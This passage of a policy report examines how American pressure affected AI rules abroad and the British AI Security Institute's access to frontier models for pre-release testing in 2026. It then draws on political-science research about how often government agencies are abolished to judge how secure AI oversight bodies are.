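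The EU and the United States promised in a joint statement in August 2025 to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The European Commission maintained that its digital laws were not part of the deal. On 24 November Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, told EU ministers in Brussels that they would have to change their digital rules to get lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. Five days earlier, the Commission had published its plan to delay the AI Act's high-risk obligations, so Lutnick's offer cannot have caused the plan. Earlier American complaints might have contributed to it.

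South Korea similarly promised, in a November 2025 joint fact sheet with the United States, that its laws on digital services would not discriminate against American companies or put unnecessary barriers in their way. The fact sheet mentions network fees and online platforms but not the AI Basic Act. Two months later, South Korea suspended penalties under that act. American pressure could explain this, but complaints from Korean companies explain it equally well, and the suspension covers Korean and foreign companies alike.

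### The network's new name

The international network of institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, six months after the American institute, the network's first chair, did the same. Britain's institute became the network's coordinator that December, and a British minister still listed the United States among the members in January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament.

It is unclear who asked for the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Most likely, the other members wanted to keep the United States in the network and chose words that the Trump administration could accept, since it supports measurement and evaluation. Counting the renaming as a retreat by each member would distort a comparison between countries, because it would count one joint decision about ten times.

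### How British testers lost access to Mythos 5.1

American decisions affected Britain more directly in 2026, because they helped determine which models its institute could test. In April Anthropic had given the institute an early version of Mythos. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the institute published its results within six days of the company's announcement. Politico asked officials from eight national cyber-security agencies in Europe about the model, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. Even that agency could not test the model directly, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

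The American government first openly cut off foreign users on 12 June, when the Commerce Department barred anyone who was not a US national from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries. Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later, and the department lifted the restrictions within three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the repeated changes of policy. In August a group of senators asked the administration to explain within 30 days its approach to limiting access, and argued for a framework set by statute (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

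Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to widen access at home and abroad (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This was the first time Anthropic had left the UK AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

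Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The letter and Anthropic's announcement show that British testers did not have access to this model, but neither shows that the White House was the reason. When the Liberal Democrat leader asked about this in the Commons, Burnham replied with general remarks about AI's risks and benefits for national security, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

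### The reported White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the American government had reviewed them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, had told the US centre to stop publishing in June. The official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

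A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Publicly, the British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with the American government and the companies. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House confirmed the request.

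There probably was such a request, because the anonymous sources came from both governments. It is less certain that the request was the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote only that the company appeared to have complied, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* pointed out that withholding one model might be a single decision instead of a policy. The official told Politico that an American review had come first "with every new frontier model". If so, American officials must have finished reviewing Astra before the British tests.

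Politico had described a request that two companies wait, but some coverage made the restriction sound broader. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States. A request is easier to reverse than a ban but also harder to challenge. Companies and Congress could read the June restrictions in a formal directive, while outsiders must rely on anonymous officials to learn about a private request.

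### What resumed on 12 October

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said Britain had spent several weeks working with the American government and the developers to "retain" pre-release access to the most powerful models. The talks included a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland.

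LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the White House reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Bloomberg also described the outcome as a reversal of American policy. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. In his speech, Narayan named only one model, and it came from Google, which the reported request had not covered. The speech therefore confirms that the institute was testing new models, but not that Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1.

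When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He wants Britain to develop more AI itself, but that will take years, and Britain has no major developer of its own.

### Surviving at home without a model to test

In September 2026 the British institute had government support, a skilled staff and far more money than the US centre, but it could not test one of the most capable models in the world. On the measures used for the other bodies, it kept its legal existence, mandate and money but lost access. If the White House request was the cause, the institute lost access because of a government that British voters cannot remove.

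Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. Farrell proposed combining British expertise with the EU's power to enforce rules. Either approach would help if a company refused to cooperate, but would help less if the company's own government told it to wait, because the company would then have to disobey one of the two governments. The EU's rules on general-purpose models also apply only to models offered in the EU, so a developer that restricts a model to American organisations could stay outside the AI Office's jurisdiction.

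A loss of access in Britain would also affect its partners. South Korea relied on British results to judge Mythos, and Canada plans to explore coordinated evaluations with Britain. Sharing results saves money and spreads scarce skills, but it also means one American decision could leave several governments without information at once.

### Economic growth as a rival explanation

Some retreats from regulation can be explained without American pressure. Labour softened its promise of an AI bill in July 2024, while Biden was president. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness appeared that September, two months before Trump won the election. In Munich Kyle cited the British government's plan for AI, published a week before Trump's inauguration, as a way to end "a decade of slow growth". Canada's AI and Data Act also died before the inauguration. These governments had their own reasons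 to favour growth, although American pressure may have sped up their retreat or made it easier to defend.

The content of the AI Omnibus also suggests domestic causes. Lawmakers eased the rules for machinery and other products important to European manufacturers, but not the rules for general-purpose models. A Commission acting mainly to please Washington would more likely have relaxed the rules for American developers.

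Dated drafts and meeting records would best separate the two explanations. If officials were already preparing a delay before American negotiators raised the subject, domestic worries were probably decisive. If they removed a provision soon after an American demand, as Canada did with its digital tax, pressure would be the better explanation. Comparing countries that depend heavily on American trade and security with countries that depend on them less would also help. If pressure was the cause, the more dependent countries should have weakened their rules more, even where economic growth was similar.

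A change in American policy would provide another test of why other governments dropped AI rules. If they revived those rules after the United States stopped opposing them, American opposition had probably mattered. If they did not, domestic concerns would be a more convincing explanation.

British policy in late 2026 suggests that American influence has limits. Burnham called for a single set of global principles for AI in September, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, Burnham still hopes to have an agreement signed at the G20 summit in November 2027, where he will have to persuade the United States, among other governments.

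## What research on government agencies says about abolition

All seven AI oversight bodies in this comparison still exist, but the oldest opened only about three years ago. Political scientists have followed hundreds of other public agencies for up to fifty years and recorded many closures. Their findings give a rough idea of how often governments abolish agencies and what raises the risk, which helps in judging how much the survival of these seven bodies proves.

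### How researchers measure the risk

Researchers usually measure the risk of abolition with the hazard rate, which is the chance that a government will abolish an agency in a given year if the agency still exists when the year begins. With a constant hazard rate h, an agency's chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)^n. At 4% a year, about two-thirds of agencies would survive ten years and three in ten would survive thirty.

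Researchers estimate an average hazard rate by dividing the number of closures by the number of agency-years observed. An agency observed for ten years contributes ten agency-years. This measure is fairer than the share of agencies that closed, because an agency founded last year has had little time to close.

### Why Kaufman and Lewis reached different pictures

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal*, examined the common opinion that government agencies hardly ever die. He compared the organisations in American executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 421 organisations on the two lists, only 27 had closed. That was about 15% of the organisations that existed in 1923, a hazard rate of roughly 0.3% a year.

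Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found far more closures than Kaufman did. He used a government directory to list 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and 251 of them had closed by the end of that period. His article gives the share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The hazard rate was about 3.8% a year over 6,550 agency-years, more than ten times Kaufman's.

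Part of the difference comes from the samples, because Kaufman's two lists leave out every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Suppose a government creates ten agencies a year for fifty years and closes 4% of the existing ones each year. About 280 of the 500 new agencies would be gone by the end, and a researcher who compared only the first and last lists would miss all of those closures.

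These missing agencies cannot explain why so few of the organisations on Kaufman's first list closed, but those organisations had already survived their early years by 1923. Lewis adds that agencies from before 1933 were more likely to have a statute, and that agencies inside cabinet departments, the only kind Kaufman studied, may last longer than independent ones.

Lewis also defined closure fairly broadly. He did not count an agency as closed if it only changed its name or moved intact to a new parent organisation. But he did count it as closed if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff carried on some of the work elsewhere. Many of his 251 closures were therefore reorganisations in which the government kept the function.

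The AI bodies are new, so their prospects are better judged from Lewis's figures on what happens to new agencies than from Kaufman's, which mainly show how long established agencies last.

### The effect of a hostile party in the United States

Lewis argued that opponents who fail to prevent an agency's creation will try to destroy it when they gain power. One of his examples is the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, whose forecasts of cotton prices had angered members of Congress. President Dwight Eisenhower's agriculture secretary closed it after the change of party in 1953 and gave its work to two other agencies.

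Lewis tested the argument with a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies an agency's hazard rate while holding the others constant. A president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created raised the hazard rate by about 67%. The rate was also about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress as when control was divided. A new House majority had no clear effect on its own.

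The risk of abolition was highest when full control of government passed from one party to the other. Lewis estimated that such a change raised the hazard of abolition by 236%, and that agencies that went through it were about 20% less likely to survive for ten years.

Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action. The statute itself may not account for the whole difference, because agencies that get through Congress usually have broad support, which would offer some protection even without a statute.

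### The age of greatest risk

The AI bodies' survival so far would be weak evidence about their future if young agencies were the safest, and more reassuring if agencies were most at risk in their first years. Older theories disagreed on when the risk is highest. According to one, it is highest when an agency is created and falls as the agency gains loyal clients. Another implied that it starts low and rises as the coalition that created the agency breaks up.

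In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) proposed a third pattern. In their model, politicians do not know at first whether a new agency is competent and loyal. They learn from rare events, such as a scandal or a safety disaster. Because closing an agency is costly and hard to undo, they wait for more evidence even after closure starts to look worthwhile. The hazard of closure therefore starts near zero and rises as politicians identify the bad agencies. It then falls, because most of the agencies that remain have given politicians little reason to close them.

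Carpenter and Lewis tested the model on a revised version of Lewis's data that excluded temporary agencies. Of the 398 agencies, 227 had closed. The risk of closure did rise and then fall, but the timing of the peak is uncertain. In the raw data, it came at about five years. When they used a model with a separate estimate for each year, they could not tell whether the peak came in the second year or the fifth. Their abstract gives the peak as five years, but their conclusion gives it as twelve.

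On any of these estimates, even the oldest AI bodies are either in their most dangerous years or have yet to reach them.

Large budget deficits made closures less likely, although politicians often justify closures as saving money. Carpenter and Lewis attribute this to the cost of severance pay, transferring programmes and winning over an agency's defenders. Closing the Office of Technology Assessment had such costs too.

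They also compared agencies by origin. Those created by a president's executive order were the most likely to close, followed by those a department set up by its own order, and then those created by statute. The US centre has elements of both less durable types, because the Commerce Department created it under Biden's executive order.

### British agencies and a change of party

Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied 723 British public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. These were regulators, advisory committees, tribunals, grant-giving bodies and public corporations. Governments closed 420 of them over 5,713 agency-years, or about 7.4% a year.

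To measure political change, the researchers used estimates of each government's left-right position based on its annual budget speeches. They expected a body to be in more danger the further the current government stood from the one that had founded it. They found almost no effect. Each standard deviation of political distance changed the hazard by at most about 12% in either direction, at the 95% confidence level.

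This result is weaker evidence against the alternation hypothesis than it looks, because the ruling party changed only once in those 23 years, when Labour defeated the Conservatives in 1997. The other variation came from governments of the same party moving left or right. The result is therefore better evidence that ideological drift within a party did not endanger British agencies than that a change of party never does.

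The type of body mattered more. Bodies that regulated an activity had about half the risk of abolition of those that represented groups such as consumers. Bodies that provided expertise, the closest match to a testing institute, had a risk about 24% lower, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Executive bodies and departments without a minister also had a lower risk than advisory committees. The risk was higher under governments further to the right, except when public debt was high.

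Greasley and Hanretty suggest three reasons why political distance had so little effect. British governments may not design agencies to favour their own policies, so their successors have less reason to close them. Each party may also avoid closing the other's agencies because it expects retaliation later. Or agencies may adjust to a new government enough to make closure unnecessary. The third reason fits the British AI institute, which changed its priorities under Labour and later received more money.

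Their sample left out executive agencies, which carry out tasks for ministers with less independence. Separate research on those agencies, covering 1989 to 2012, found that ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created, particularly those that received close media attention. Poor performance against targets did not raise an agency's risk of closure. This suggests that in Britain a new minister can matter even when the ruling party stays the same, as it did when Burnham abolished the AI institute's parent department.

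### Moe's argument about constitutions

In the 1989 version of political scientist Terry Moe's theory, as Lewis summarises it, politicians expect to lose power eventually, so they insulate the agencies they create from their successors while they still can. In *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation*, de Figueiredo (2002) describes this as a common view among scholars. Politicians might insulate an agency by giving its director a fixed term, appointing a board from both parties or writing detailed procedures into its statute.

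Whether an agency's legal protections last depends on the constitution. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president normally have to agree before a law can change. An agency's founders can lose an election and still block repeal if they keep control of one of the three, so they have good reason to put protections into law.

In a parliamentary system like Britain's, a government with a secure majority can repeal almost anything its predecessor passed. Legal protections are therefore less reliable, so by Moe's argument politicians have less reason to create them. Moe and Michael Caldwell compared presidential and parliamentary systems in 1994. Greasley and Hanretty cite them for the point that Westminster governments therefore find it particularly hard to convince investors that a policy will last.

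The American findings fit the argument. Agencies with statutes lasted longer, and closures were rarer when the parties shared power.

The British findings are harder to reconcile with Moe's argument about design. If British agencies had only weak legal protections to rely on, a change of government should be more dangerous for them than for American agencies. Greasley and Hanretty expected a large effect for this reason and found none. Moe's argument could still be right, because a British government that can easily redirect an agency has less need to abolish it, whereas an American president may have to remove an insulated agency to change what it does. The British evidence contradicts the further claim that political opponents will often close agencies with weak legal protection.

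The average hazard was about twice as high in Britain as in the United States, but this does not support that further step because the two figures are not comparable. Greasley and Hanretty counted mergers, splits and privatisations as closures, and nearly half of their agency-years came from advisory committees, which Lewis excluded.

Moe's argument also helps explain the weak position of the US centre. The American constitution protects an agency only if Congress has put it into law, so without a statute the centre is about as exposed as Britain's institute. Of the seven bodies, the EU's AI Office comes closest to having the protection Moe describes, because changing its powers involves several institutions.

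### What a handful of survivals can show

A short record is weak evidence of how often oversight bodies are abolished. Suppose researchers watch eight bodies for three years each, or 24 body-years, and every body faces the same constant annual risk of abolition. If that risk is 3%, the chance of seeing no abolitions is 0.97^24, or about 48%. If it is 9%, the chance is 0.91^24, still about 10%.

| Yearly hazard (illustrative) | Chance of no abolition in 24 body-years | Chance that one body survives ten years |
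|---|---|---|
| 3% | 48% | 74% |
| 3.8%, the average in Lewis's data | 39% | 68% |
| 7.4%, the average in Greasley and Hanretty's data | 16% | 46% |
| 9% | 10% | 39% |
| 12% | 5% | 28% |

A record with no closures is only moderate evidence that the annual risk of closure is low. In this example, a researcher who first thought annual risks of 3% and 9% equally likely would, after seeing the record, give the 3% figure a probability of about 82%. Even if the annual risk were 12%, at which more than seven in ten bodies would close within a decade, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no closures.

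By December 2026 the seven bodies had existed for a combined total of about 17 years, and they are not independent cases. Their survival so far is therefore weak evidence that they are safe from abolition.

It is weaker still as evidence about changes of ruling party. The American, British and South Korean bodies had spent only about six years in total under a party other than their founders'. At Lewis's average hazard of closure, the chance of no closure in six years is about four in five. If a hostile president raised that hazard by 67%, the chance would still be about two in three. All these bodies could easily have survived even if the American finding applied to every country, so they cannot show that the finding doesn't apply everywhere.

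Counting only the testing institutes and the AI Office also risks repeating the flaw in Kaufman's sample. The three older British AI bodies that Sunak's government closed or absorbed existed for a combined 16 years or so. Adding them brings the total to about 33 years, with one closure if only the AI Council counts and three under a broader definition, or a closure rate of 3% or 9% a year. The higher rate is probably an overestimate, since the British bodies were noticed partly because they had ended, and the count omits similar bodies that survived in other countries.

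### Which findings apply to AI testing institutes

The effects of hostile presidents and statutes found in American research probably run in the same direction here, but may differ in size. In 2025 and 2026 the US centre faced a president from a different party than its founder's, and the president's party controlled both chambers of Congress. Lewis's results associate each condition with a higher hazard of abolition. The second condition ends in January 2027, when Democrats take over Congress. But divided government may protect the centre less than it protects agencies with a statute, because Congress can do less to stop a closure that a minister can order alone.

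Whether average hazard rates apply to the AI institutes is less clear. Lewis excluded research institutions, advisory bodies and offices too small for the government directory, and the institutes resemble all of these in some way. Greasley and Hanretty excluded units inside ministries, such as the British institute. Labour's abandoned plan to make it an arm's-length body would have made it the kind of body they studied, possibly one of the safer executive bodies. Both datasets also end before governments had bodies that depended on a few companies for access to what they test.

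A small agency may be in less danger of abolition than its size suggests. Lewis used a separate line in the federal budget as a rough sign that an agency was large, and found that it made no clear difference to survival. The research on British executive agencies, however, found that those less dependent on government money were somewhat safer. This is a concern for AI institutes, most of which rely on public budgets.

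Definitions of closure can also cover changes that strengthen an agency. The draft Great American AI Act would move the US centre out of NIST and give it new functions and far more money. If Congress also renamed it, the change could count under Lewis's rules as the closure of one agency and the creation of another, even though the centre would be much stronger.

These studies also count an agency as a survivor however much it has lost, and this opposite error matters more for AI oversight. Carpenter and Lewis set aside agencies that governments had made ineffective by cutting their budgets, partly because they considered such cases rare. By this standard, the US centre counts as having survived 2026.

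Studies of whether agencies survive can miss cuts to their responsibilities, as happened at Britain's Food Standards Agency. A Labour government set it up in 2000, after a series of food scares, to make food safety more independent of ministers. When a Conservative-led coalition took office in 2010, newspapers reported that it might abolish the agency. The coalition kept the agency but moved responsibility for food labelling and authenticity back to ministers' departments. Sellers were later found to have passed off horse meat as beef, and Greasley and Hanretty recount that the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes. The agency would still count as a survivor in Greasley and Hanretty's data.

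Carpenter and Lewis argue that visible failures also lead politicians to close agencies. One of their examples is the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated savings institutions. Congress abolished it in 1989 after hundreds of those institutions had collapsed. Carpenter and Lewis did not test whether closures generally follow such failures. If so, an AI institute could be in more danger after it misses a serious flaw in a model than after its founders lose an election.
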